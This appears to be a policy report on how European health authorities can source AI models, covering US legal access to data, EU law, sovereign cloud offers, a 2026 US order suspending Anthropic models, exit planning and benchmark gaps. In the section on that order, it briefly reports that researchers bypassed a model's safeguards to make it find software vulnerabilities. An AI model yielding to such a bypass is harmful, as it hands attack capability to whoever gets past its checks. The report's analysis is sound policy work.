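The CLOUD Act of 2018 grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin and refused to give to US investigators. Congress settled it by requiring providers to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. Possession and custody cover data on a company's own machines, while control extends to data it has the right to obtain from someone else, such as a subsidiary. Some American courts also count data that the company has only the practical ability to obtain. A data centre in the EU therefore gives no protection against such an order on routes A and B. On route C, a US court would first need jurisdiction over the European host, which it might find if the host has an American office or American customers.

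The Act does not provide for bulk collection. To read the content of a file, investigators need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause that the file contains evidence of a crime. The supplier can ask the court to cancel the warrant. However, the Act's special procedure for conflicts with foreign law covers only countries that have a data-access agreement with the United States. The United Kingdom and Australia have one, and the EU began negotiating one in 2019. Without an agreement, a supplier has to rely on the court's general willingness to weigh foreign law.

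Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets US intelligence agencies order US communications and cloud providers to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. The agencies need neither a judge's approval for each target nor any suspicion of a crime. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives the official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. The agencies select people by identifiers such as email addresses, so they could plausibly target a health minister's account but not a hospital's whole archive.

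Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, but collection continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that, under the transition rules, orders and directives issued before that date stay in force until they expire. The secret court that supervises them can hold a company in contempt for refusing to comply. According to the Brennan Center, a US legal policy institute, the court approved the current one-year certifications on 17 March 2026. The court ruled against Yahoo on the same point in 2008, after the company refused to comply with a directive because an earlier surveillance law had expired.

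As of late November, Congress had not decided whether to renew Section 702. The government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it (Michigan Public, 2026), which helps to explain the pressure on Congress. Two senior Democrats want to restore it before the newly elected Congress sits (Sledge, 2026). The main dispute is over whether agencies should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' information, and European buyers have little at stake in it.

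If Congress does nothing, from mid-March 2027 the agencies will need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That would protect patients much better than officials. FISA defines foreign governments and their components as foreign powers, so a European ministry automatically meets this part of the test.

### What EU law sets against it

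Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's order to disclose personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, usually a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which one state asks another to collect the evidence. The article binds suppliers in Europe, but a US court can still order disclosure. A US company that receives an order for a patient's file can cite Article 48 in court, but if it loses, it risks a penalty in the US for refusing or in the EU for complying.

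Since July 2023, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework has allowed European organisations to send personal data to participating American companies without further safeguards, because the European Commission has found US protection adequate. That finding relies on a presidential order limiting surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate, and on a Data Protection Review Court that examines complaints from Europeans. The framework does not prevent US agencies from accessing the data. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the framework's two predecessors in 2015 and 2020 because of US surveillance (WilmerHale, *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*, 2025).

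Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the current framework too, and lost on 3 September 2025. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the court held that bulk collection requires judicial review afterwards but no prior authorisation. It also held that US protection need only be "substantially equivalent" to European protection, not identical (Clifford Chance, 2025). Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025, and the case is now before the Court of Justice as C-703/25 P (Digital Policy Alert, *Latombe filed appeal against General Court dismissal of challenge*).

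The law professor Theodore Christakis, writing for the Cross-Border Data Forum, expects the Court to declare the appeal inadmissible because the framework affects Latombe in the same way as millions of other users. The framework would then survive without the EU's highest court examining it. Nash (2025), in *The European Commission’s Rejection of Latombe*, calls the framework politically fragile, and he has a point, since a US president could revoke the order it relies on in a day.

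If the framework fell, the health authority would need another legal ground for its supplier to send account details or usage statistics to the United States. Keeping all data in the EU avoids that problem, but the supplier remains just as exposed to the CLOUD Act.

### A French company under a Canadian order

The OVHcloud case is the best evidence on whether European ownership helps keep data from foreign authorities. In April 2024 Canada's federal police obtained an order for subscriber details and metadata, but not the content of any communication, linked to four IP addresses. The servers were in France, the United Kingdom and Australia.

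An Ontario judge upheld the order against both the Canadian subsidiary and the French parent, which has no offices in Canada. The judge reasoned that the parent had a "virtual presence" there because the group runs Canadian data centres and presents itself online as one global business. France's blocking statute forbids such disclosure, but the judge gave it little weight because France rarely enforces it. privacylawyer.ca's *What digital sovereignty?* (2025), a Canadian lawyer's detailed critique, objects that a court should respect a foreign law even if prosecutors seldom use it. The French government had offered to speed up a request under the treaty between the two countries, so the police could have obtained the data lawfully.

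Techzine's *Canadian court may threaten European sovereignty* gives the deadline as 27 October 2025. In France, compliance would have exposed OVHcloud's staff to up to six months in prison and fines of up to €90,000 per violation, according to heise's *Canadian Court*. The company appealed, and by August 2026 Canada was threatening it with criminal prosecution for not complying, according to Boero (2026) in *Le Canada menace d'attaquer en justice le Français OVHcloud*.

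The OVHcloud case shows that a European company with foreign business can receive a foreign disclosure order. ICLE treats it as proof that ownership cannot stop such an order. But more than two years after the order, OVHcloud was still refusing to comply, with the French government's support and with its head office, its management and the requested records outside Canada. A US company facing a final US order is not in a comparable position to refuse. European ownership does not give immunity, but it turns a disclosure order that a court could enforce directly into a conflict between two states.

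Geist (2026), in *What If the U.S. Demanded This?*, describes a leaked draft statement under which Canada would seek associated status under the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), which would open the third assurance level to its cloud companies. A country with that status must not have powers over providers that conflict with EU limits on foreign access, so it would be odd for the Commission to recognise Canada while Canadian prosecutors pursue OVHcloud for obeying French law.

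### What is known about actual disclosures

On 10 June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public procurement asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that data on French citizens held for public bodies would never go to US authorities without French consent. He answered under oath that he could not, and added that no such transfer had ever happened. Press reports mostly quoted the first part of his answer.

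Since it began counting in July 2020, Amazon's cloud division has reported no disclosure to the US government of content that companies or governments store outside the United States. This is evidence that US orders for such content are rare. The count excludes metadata, however, and US law lets companies publish the number of national security orders only in broad bands, such as 0 to 249 in half a year. Orders also often bar the provider from telling the customer. The figures are therefore better evidence about criminal investigations than about intelligence gathering.

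In March 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions, found that the Commission had broken data protection law in its use of Microsoft 365. The Commission had not specified clearly enough what personal data Microsoft could collect and for what purposes, and had not ensured adequate protection for data leaving the EU. The Supervisor ordered the Commission to stop, from 9 December 2024, all data flows from its use of Microsoft 365 to Microsoft and its subcontractors in countries without an adequacy decision.

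The Supervisor closed the case in July 2025, after the Commission and Microsoft had rewritten their contract. The contract now sets out the purposes of processing, limits transfers to listed recipients and countries, and provides that, for data in Europe, only EU or national law can require Microsoft to disclose it or to keep a request secret. If Microsoft broke that last clause, the Commission could sue for breach of contract, but the clause does not bind an American court. The case was about what the contract allowed and involved no known disclosure to a foreign government. The Commission, one of the most powerful customers in Europe, needed 16 months to get a lawful contract, and a regional health authority would depend on Microsoft offering it the same terms.

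### What encryption can and cannot hide

Encryption protects stored case files when only the contracting authority holds the keys, since the CLOUD Act does not oblige a provider to be able to decrypt what it stores. Buyers need to check what a provider means by "customer-managed keys", because the term can also cover keys that the customer controls but the provider keeps in its own system and uses whenever the service needs them. As ICLE notes, such a provider can still decrypt the data on demand.

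Even exclusive control of the encryption keys cannot hide a prompt, because the model has to process it in readable form. Researchers can run small models on encrypted text, but the method is far too slow for daily use with a large model. The practical alternative is for the supplier to delete prompts after processing them, so that it cannot hand them over if an order arrives later.

A court can override a promise to delete data, however. In May 2025 the judge in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted, and the order applied until late September. It covered ordinary customers of OpenAI's API but not those with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no copies of their prompts to preserve. This gives buyers on route A a strong reason to get approval for zero data retention before submitting any real files.

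Confidential computing is meant to protect text while the model works on it. The processor sets aside an area of memory and encrypts it with keys that never leave the chip. It also signs a statement identifying the software running there, which is called attestation. The contracting authority's server checks this statement and then sends the prompt, encrypted so that only the protected area can read it. An administrator at the cloud company who looks into the machine's memory sees encrypted data.

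It has three known weaknesses:

- **Physical access.** In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000, placed between processor and memory, to extract secret keys from the latest Intel and AMD server protections. The company best placed to do this is the host, which is the company that a foreign government might put under pressure.
- **The chip makers.** Intel, AMD and Nvidia, all American, supply the hardware and the keys behind the signed statements.
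- **The software inside.** Attestation identifies the program but does not show that it behaves well. If a closed supplier's abuse filter runs in the protected area and writes prompts to a log, the protection ends there.

Even so, the technology makes compliance much harder, because a supplier that uses it and keeps no logs would have to tamper with its own machines instead of copying a log. US courts have never settled whether they can order a supplier to do that. In 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock an attacker's iPhone, but dropped the case before an appeal court could decide. According to ICLE, the Commission's own impact assessment recommends designs that make compliance with a foreign order technically, operationally or legally impossible, whoever owns the provider. Such a design exists for stored files, but for prompts it exists only on machines that the foreign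 state's companies do not run.

### What the "sovereign" offers change

The hyperscalers use the word "sovereign" for arrangements that alter the prompt's path to very different degrees.

| Offer | Who runs the model's memory | Who keeps the logs | Whom a US order could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data kept in the EU (Microsoft's EU Data Boundary) | Microsoft, in EU data centres | Microsoft, in the EU | Microsoft |
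| Separate EU subsidiary (Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, opened in Brandenburg in January 2026) | An Amazon subsidiary with staff resident in the EU | The subsidiary, in the EU | Amazon, as the owner |
| European operator using US software (S3NS with Google, Bleu with Microsoft) | The European operator | The European operator | Google or Microsoft, which should hold no customer data |
| Disconnected copy on the buyer's premises (Google's air-gapped cloud) | The authority or its contractor | The authority or its contractor | Google, which receives nothing |

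Keeping data in the EU solves the problem of routine transfers, and would still help if the Data Privacy Framework fell, but it does not stop US authorities from compelling a US provider to disclose the data. Whether Amazon's separate subsidiary could resist such an order is less clear. Its staff and managers in Germany answer to EU law and could refuse an instruction from the parent company, and Amazon has built the service to run without its other regions. But a US judge would ask whether the parent controls the subsidiary, and a parent normally controls a company it wholly owns. The separation makes disclosure slower and more visible, but no court has yet tested it.

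The supplier's access to the data changes decisively when the American company neither runs the machines nor owns the operator. The company then has no possession or custody of the prompts, and its only control seems to be through software updates, which the operator can inspect. The same reasoning applies when the model runs in a building with no outside connection. Google offers its Gemini models in this form, so this option is available even for a closed American model. No prompt leaves the building, although the contracting authority still cannot inspect the weights and depends on Google for new versions.

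The model has to be available in the protected service. In September 2025 SAP and OpenAI announced that they would offer OpenAI's models to the German public sector through Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary that runs on Microsoft's technology. A health authority considering this should ask where OpenAI monitors for abuse, because keeping the monitoring logs in California would undo the benefit of a German operator.

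### Prompts as training data

Training a model on personal data creates a more lasting exposure than logging the data. A supplier can delete a log entry, but it cannot reliably remove one patient's history from a model's weights. Researchers have repeatedly got language models to reproduce passages from their training data, so anyone who later obtains the weights, by court order or by theft, might recover some of that data.

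The large suppliers exclude business customers' prompts from training by default, so the greater everyday danger is that a doctor pastes a file into a personal chatbot account, where the supplier may train on conversations unless the user objects. This is more likely if the authority provides no approved assistant, whichever route it intends to choose later. Tuning a model on the supplier's own platform also needs care, because the training files and the adapted model then remain stored there.

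Warso and Irion complain that CADA's ban on training leaves out some customer data, and the wording supports them. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2026) uses the broad term "customer data" for what must stay in the EU, but its ban on training covers only data generated by using the service. Read literally, the ban covers the letter that the assistant writes but may not cover the patient's file that the clinician puts in.

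The ban has another gap, because it applies only to AI systems operated by a foreign state or a company established outside the EU. Most US hyperscalers serve European customers through subsidiaries in Ireland or Luxembourg. Such a subsidiary could train its own AI system inside the EU without breaching the clause, although the GDPR would still require a legal basis for the training. Warso and Irion's proposal to require the public body's permission would close both gaps.

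### How much each route lowers the risk

The amount of readable text differs more between configurations than between countries. Suppose the health authority's 2,000 users each send five prompts a day, and the model needs ten seconds for each. On route A with the default 30-day log, the developer holds about 210,000 readable prompts at any time (21 working days' worth). With zero retention it holds three or four. Zero retention removes the archive that could be obtained through a later order, leaked by a careless employee or stolen. It does not protect future prompts if an agency can order a company to copy them as they arrive, and Section 702 directives do require continuing assistance.

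Moving from route B to route C removes the operator that a US court can order directly, provided that the host's own suppliers and the assistant's server are also European. The host can still come under the kind of pressure that OVHcloud faces, which a buyer can reduce by choosing a host without business in the country it fears. Route D removes the outside operator altogether, which leaves hacking as the main way in for a foreign intelligence service. A regional authority with two engineers may well defend its servers less competently than Microsoft defends its own. For an authority with weak security, moving patients' files in-house could increase the chance that an outsider reads them.

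There is no published case in which the US government obtained a European public body's content from an American cloud. For appointment letters, this and zero retention are a reasonable basis for choosing the better model, as long as the data protection assessment supports it. Intelligence agencies have far more reason to want a trade ministry's negotiating drafts, a police force's informant files, or the medical records of a minister, judge or refugee. If such data were disclosed, the authority would probably never find out and could not undo it. Such data belongs on route C or D, or with a European operator that keeps the American supplier out, even if the model there is somewhat worse.

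## Whether a foreign government or supplier can cut off a model

On 12 June 2026, two of the world's most capable AI models went offline within hours of a US government order requiring their developer to keep foreigners from using them.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days earlier. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on general sale, while only a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cyber-defence programme, could use Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time on a Friday and covered every foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers,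 including Americans. Its other models kept working.

The Commerce Department did not publish its letter. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that weaker models on the market could find the same vulnerabilities.

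Some observers suspected that the government was targeting Anthropic itself. President Trump had called it a "Radical Left AI company" (Fortune, 2026), and the Department of War had designated it a supply chain risk in February. The motive affects how a European buyer should prepare. If the government was targeting Anthropic, a second American supplier would be an adequate backup. If it was worried about what the models could do, every leading American model is at risk. The second explanation gained support on 26 June, when OpenAI, at the government's request, released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners.

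The legal basis should also concern buyers. The department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs an export licence. It often sends such letters about chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter treated remote use of a model as an export. The department had taken the opposite view of cloud software in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. If the new reading stands, the US government can stop any model service run by an American company, even if the weights never leave the company's servers. An American customer with staff in Canada sued, but the court may have nothing to decide now that the controls have ended.

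On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) promised customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft access "as quickly as possible". The product customers got back differed slightly from the one they had tested, because Anthropic had added a filter. It blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also caught more harmless coding requests, which an older model, Opus 4.8, then answered.

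### Who in Europe lost access

The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and NATO among the organisations that lost access to Mythos. For ENISA this appears to be wrong. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reports that the agency was still negotiating the terms of secure access in early June. In Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*, an ENISA official confirmed that it had no active access, so it lost only an offer. The Next Web adds that the order cut off European governments, but names none. There seems to be no public record of an EU public body losing an AI service it relied on. This is plausible, since few contracting authorities could adopt a model in the three days that Fable 5 was on sale.

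The political reaction was much larger than the practical damage. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", as Kroet reported. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen called for measures to reduce dependence to be adopted quickly (China Daily (2026)). AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) describes calls for AI sovereignty from politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal, Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders. The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, wrote in *Dependence Day?* that the long-feared "kill switch" had materialised.

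The EU opened talks with the White House, and the UK government asked for an exemption but was told there was "zero chance". ENISA met Anthropic on 18 June, but they had arranged the meeting before the order. The models became available again after Anthropic negotiated with the US Commerce Department, and there is no sign that European diplomacy sped this up.

### American review before release

Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order on reviewing frontier models, under which developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access before release. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, describes a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities that would determine which models qualify. The government would also help choose the "trusted partners" who receive such a model early. The executive order disclaims any mandatory licensing,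 but the Center for American Progress considers the arrangement voluntary in name only (*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August and kept it secret, so European buyers cannot check what might delay the next model. OpenAI objected to government vetting as a "long-term default" (RANE, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026).

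| Model | First release | European access |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos | April 2026, to selected partners | ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September, without the newer 5.1 |
| Fable 5 | 9 June, general | Lost on 12 June, back from 1 July |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June, to partners the US government had vetted | Wider release promised within weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | ENISA had it within about a week |

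The September dates come from The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* and Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. A health authority that uses a model to draft letters is not harmed if a new model arrives a month late, because the old one still works. Delay matters more in cyber defence. If American hospitals can search their systems for weaknesses with the strongest model months before European hospitals can, European hospitals may remain open to attacks that others have already learned to prevent.

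The AI Act gives the Commission some leverage to get access to models for testing. In May, Regnier said that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would ensure it received access to Mythos if needed (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). The Commission has not disclosed whether the prospect of enforcement influenced Anthropic. A regulator's right to examine a model does not give hospitals or ministries a right to use it.

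### Sanctions and the International Criminal Court

Unlike export controls, which restrict a product, sanctions restrict dealings with a person or organisation. In February 2025 the US government sanctioned Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. In May the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

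Microsoft denied that it had ever stopped or suspended its services to the court. It said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. In both versions, Khan lost his account and his colleagues kept theirs, but it is unclear whether Microsoft or the court disconnected him.

That October the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German federal government. Having several American suppliers offers limited protection against sanctions. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court whom the United States sanctioned in August 2025, told Le Monde that American companies including Amazon and PayPal had closed his accounts.

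CADA would help here, because its safeguard against foreign sanctions applies from level 2 upwards. European sanctions can also lead suppliers to cut off customers outside the EU. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, days after the EU sanctioned the refiner. Microsoft restored the service once Nayara went to court.

### How often services end, and why

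| Cause | What has happened | Typical notice |
|---|---|---|
| A state orders the supplier to stop | Rare. Italy's data protection regulator acted against ChatGPT in 2023 and DeepSeek in 2025, and the US government against Anthropic in 2026 | None, or a few days |
| A state sanctions the customer | Rare for public institutions; the International Criminal Court is the main European case | None, or a few days |
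| The supplier leaves a market | No large developer is known to have left the whole EU. OpenAI cut off users in China in July 2024 | About two weeks in the Chinese case |
| The supplier retires a version | Routine | Two months to a year |
| The supplier raises the price | Occasional for models, which have mostly become cheaper; common in other business software | Often at renewal |

Developers have more often kept new products out of the EU than withdrawn existing ones. Meta, for example, excluded companies based in the EU from the licence for its Llama models that process images. Two of the three state orders in the table came from a European regulator, and buying from a European supplier does not protect against such orders.

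Of the ways a buyer can lose access to a model, retirement by the supplier is the only one the buyer can be sure of. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and removed it from its API in October 2025, after about ten weeks' notice. OpenAI withdrew the preview of GPT-4.5 from its API less than five months after launch. A health authority with a three-year contract for a closed model should therefore expect to change versions at least once, and probably twice.

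A price rise can force a buyer to stop using a product as effectively as a ban. After the American company Broadcom bought the software maker VMware, it offered Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency for roads and waterways, a new subscription at almost double the price. In June 2025 a court in The Hague ordered Broadcom to support the agency for up to two years while it moved to another product, a remedy few public bodies could rely on.

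### What would have kept the assistant running

ICLE argues that no ownership rule, level 4 certificate or requirement for EU staff would have preserved access in June, because CADA regulates the cloud and the order concerned the models. That is correct for access to Fable 5. But a health authority needs summaries and letters, which other models can also write. Whether it could have kept producing them depended on the route and on what it had prepared.

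Suppose the authority had moved its assistant to Fable 5 on the day after its release. On route A, the model would have been gone by Saturday morning. The authority could have gone back to Opus 4.8 by changing a setting, provided that it had kept the old instructions and test results. (An authority that insisted on zero data retention could not have used Fable 5 at all, because Anthropic required 30 days' retention for it.)

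On route B, the EU data centre would have made no difference, and the model would have come back later than on route A. The authority's one advantage would have been that hyperscalers sell several developers' models under one contract, which helps if an order targets a single developer but not if it targets the hyperscaler. On routes C and D, the assistant would have kept working unless the European supplier was reselling Fable 5.

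Nobody has tested how a cutoff would affect a closed American model whose weights are already with a European operator or on the authority's own premises. The machines would keep running, but the letter also covered re-exports and transfers within a country. An operator that kept serving users might therefore have risked US penalties, and the developer could not have sent updates. The same uncertainty applies to contracts that place a copy of the weights with a European trustee for emergencies, because handing over the copy after an order could itself require a US licence.

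European offices lost 12 working days of access in June. If the health authority's 2,000 users each write five letters a day, and each letter takes ten minutes longer without an assistant, an outage of that length adds 20,000 hours of work, or €800,000 at €40 an hour. A fallback model whose drafts each need one more minute of correction would reduce the loss to €80,000, saving €720,000. The in-house model costs about €195,000 a year on the earlier estimate. On these invented figures, keeping it on standby for letters pays for itself only if a complete outage like this happens at least about once every four years.

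An open-weight model rented from a European host is the cheaper backup, because the authority pays little for it until it needs it. A model installed on the authority's own servers is easier to justify for ambulance dispatch, but it must be in place and tested before a cut-off order comes. An authority that started buying servers on 15 June would still have been waiting for them on 1 July.

### The limit set by chips

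Because CADA's sovereignty levels leave out hardware, a provider could hold a level 4 certificate and still be unable to replace a broken AI chip. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced chips to 17 of the 27 member states, including Poland and Portugal. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before it took effect.

If chip sales stopped, installed chips would typically last about five years, though their driver software needs security updates from the manufacturer. An authority can get more use out of its hardware by running a smaller model, and a European host can reserve its remaining capacity for essential services. Hosts that had planned to expand to meet the demand created by CADA would be affected first.

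### Why switching is hard

The difficulties in replacing a model come from what the authority has built around it. Connecting to a new model is often easy, because many suppliers accept requests in the same format, so an engineer may only have to change an address and a name.

The authority's staff will have adjusted their written instructions, or prompts, to suit one model. A prompt that makes one model list every allergy may make another mention them within a paragraph, where they are easy to miss. If the authority has trained a closed model further on its own letters, the supplier keeps the trained model, and the authority can take only its training examples and use them to train another. Integrations are a third obstacle to switching, especially when the authority uses a supplier's own tools for searching files or storing conversations. In August 2025 OpenAI gave developers a year to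 stop using one such product, its Assistants interface, and even those staying with OpenAI had to rewrite their software.

Re-testing takes most of the clinicians' time. If two clinicians each check a new model's summaries of 300 anonymised files, at ten minutes per summary, the work takes 100 hours and costs €4,000. That is small compared with the losses above, but the delay matters more. It would be almost impossible to find 100 free hours among clinicians in the week of an outage, and there would be a strong temptation to skip the tests.

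### What the Data Act covers

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers of cloud and similar services the right to switch providers. A hosted model probably counts as such a service. The contract may require no more than two months' notice. The old provider must then complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. It must keep the service running during the move, and the customer then has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data. From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for switching.

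For the health authority, this covers prompts, outputs and other data that its use has generated. It does not cover the weights, which belong to the developer, so it probably does not cover a version that the supplier has tuned for the authority. The new provider also has no duty to make its model behave like the old one.

The larger gap is that the rules assume the supplier can still provide the service. They give an authority time to leave a supplier that has become too expensive, but they did not help anyone on the evening of 12 June.

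### A tested exit plan

Since January 2025 EU law has required banks to keep documented and tested exit plans for IT services that support critical functions. Most health authorities have no equivalent duty for AI, but they could write much the same requirement into a contract. A useful plan would contain:

- a list of every process that uses the model, and how long each can do without it
- a second model from a different developer, ideally in a different country, with its latest results on the authority's own test files
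- copies of the prompts, test files and training examples, stored outside the supplier's platform
- a named person who may order the switch, and the events that trigger it
- instructions for working without any assistant
- contract terms on notice before a version retires, a refund of prepaid credit, and exit without penalty after a cut-off.

A written plan for switching models does little to show that the switch would work. Once or twice a year, the authority should move real, low-risk work to the second model for a day, time the change, and count the corrections. Sending it a small share of routine letters all the time would be even better, because staff would get to know its mistakes.

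The authority should also state the conditions for replacing the model in the original tender. The current directive allows changes of any value during a contract if the tender contained a clear and precise clause providing for them, so the authority could then replace the model without a new competition. Without such a clause, it would have to rely on the emergency procedure, which is open only for events it could not have foreseen. Since June 2026, it would be difficult to argue that the loss of an American model was unforeseeable.

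## How European and open models compare with the leading closed ones

A European authority's exit plan depends on how good the replacement model is. The replacement will often be open-weight, European, or both. How much worse it performs than the best American model depends on what staff use it for.

### Scores in late 2026

The testing company Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index, which gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra at about 62 points and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60, according to the company's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had scored 46 in late October. The strongest European one, Mistral Large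 4, scored 26.

Mistral Large 4 is still a large step forward for its developer, whose previous best model, Mistral Medium 3.5, scores 5. But Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, scores 36. Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch on 3,800 NVIDIA processors in its own European data centres and published the weights at the end of October.

The price of use does not make up the difference. These are the costs that Artificial Analysis measured per index task:

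| Model and setting | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, maximum effort | 55 | $1.27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low effort | 35 | $0.98 |
| Mistral Large 4, high effort | 26 | $2.06 |
| Mistral Large 4, medium effort | 23 | $1.41 |

An authority that rented Mistral Large 4 would pay more than it would for GPT-6.1 Sol and get weaker results on these tasks. LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) called running costs the model's biggest flaw when the preview appeared, but the cost per task has since halved. The effort setting also matters. If an authority runs Opus 5.5 at low effort to save money, the model scores 35 in the table, well below Kimi K3.1 Pro.

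The gap looks much smaller when ordinary users judge. On the website Arena, people see two anonymous answers to their own question and vote for the better one. In the week of 16 to 22 November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3, had 1,488, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Under Arena's scoring formula, a 39-point lead means users prefer Gemini's answer about 56% of the time. But the votes only measure preference, and voters will rarely notice when a fluent summary has left something out.

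Developers' own figures need to be read with care. Mistral reports that professional graders, who did not know which model wrote which code, preferred its model's code to that of the leading Chinese open models but chose Claude Opus 5.5's code over its own in 78% of comparisons. Mistral's chart gives DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 19.3% on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0, while Artificial Analysis measured 28% for a version of the same model. The versions and the software around them may differ. Buyers should therefore compare scores only when one tester produced them all in the same way.

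### How many months open models trail

Many analysts measure the gap in time. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took an open model's score on a scale that Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time and found the first publicly available closed model to reach it. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, was 93 days behind Claude Fable 5.1 on 3 December 2026. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so Kimi had been only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

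Other estimates of the gap in general ability are similar. In May, Epoch AI, a research institute, found that open models had trailed by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index. It had put the average lag at three months in October 2025, so the gap has not been closing. The top closed score on the index rose from about 159 in April to 166 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Hugging Face's autumn review puts the lag at two to five months on some benchmarks, and running costs at about a tenth of those of closed models in some uses, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026).

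These estimates can err in both directions. The first model to pass a threshold has often had a lucky run. *How far behind are open models?* points out that testers usually try more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances at such a run and makes the lag look longer. Developers can also train a model on questions like those in a public test, which can make the lag look shorter. In October Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index, adding harder tasks and basing 60% of it on private tests or hidden answers. The open models' deficit rose from 3 points to 12. The new tests probably explain most of the increase, since the models had hardly changed.

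Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models are also more robust than open ones with similar scores, especially when assisting office workers who bring a new problem each time. This is an expert's judgement, and robustness is hard to measure, but the claim fits the October result.

For the health authority, a lag of three or four months is about as long as a tender, and probably shorter than the time it needs to approve any model for patients' files. The lag is longer for models it could run itself. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs at least two large servers. Mistral Large 4 has a trillion parameters, which at 8 bits per parameter would take up about 1,000 GB and nearly fill one such server. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards lag the best models by up to a year.

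### Which public work the gap affects

The gap varies greatly by task. The figures below come from Artificial Analysis' October tests, which predate GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2.

| Task | Best closed model | Best open model |
|---|---|---|
| Changing code so that a project's maintainer would accept it (FrontierCode 2.0) | Claude Opus 5.5, 46% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 28% |
| Carrying out scientific research on a computer (Terminal-Bench-Science) | GPT-6 Astra, 63% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 34% |
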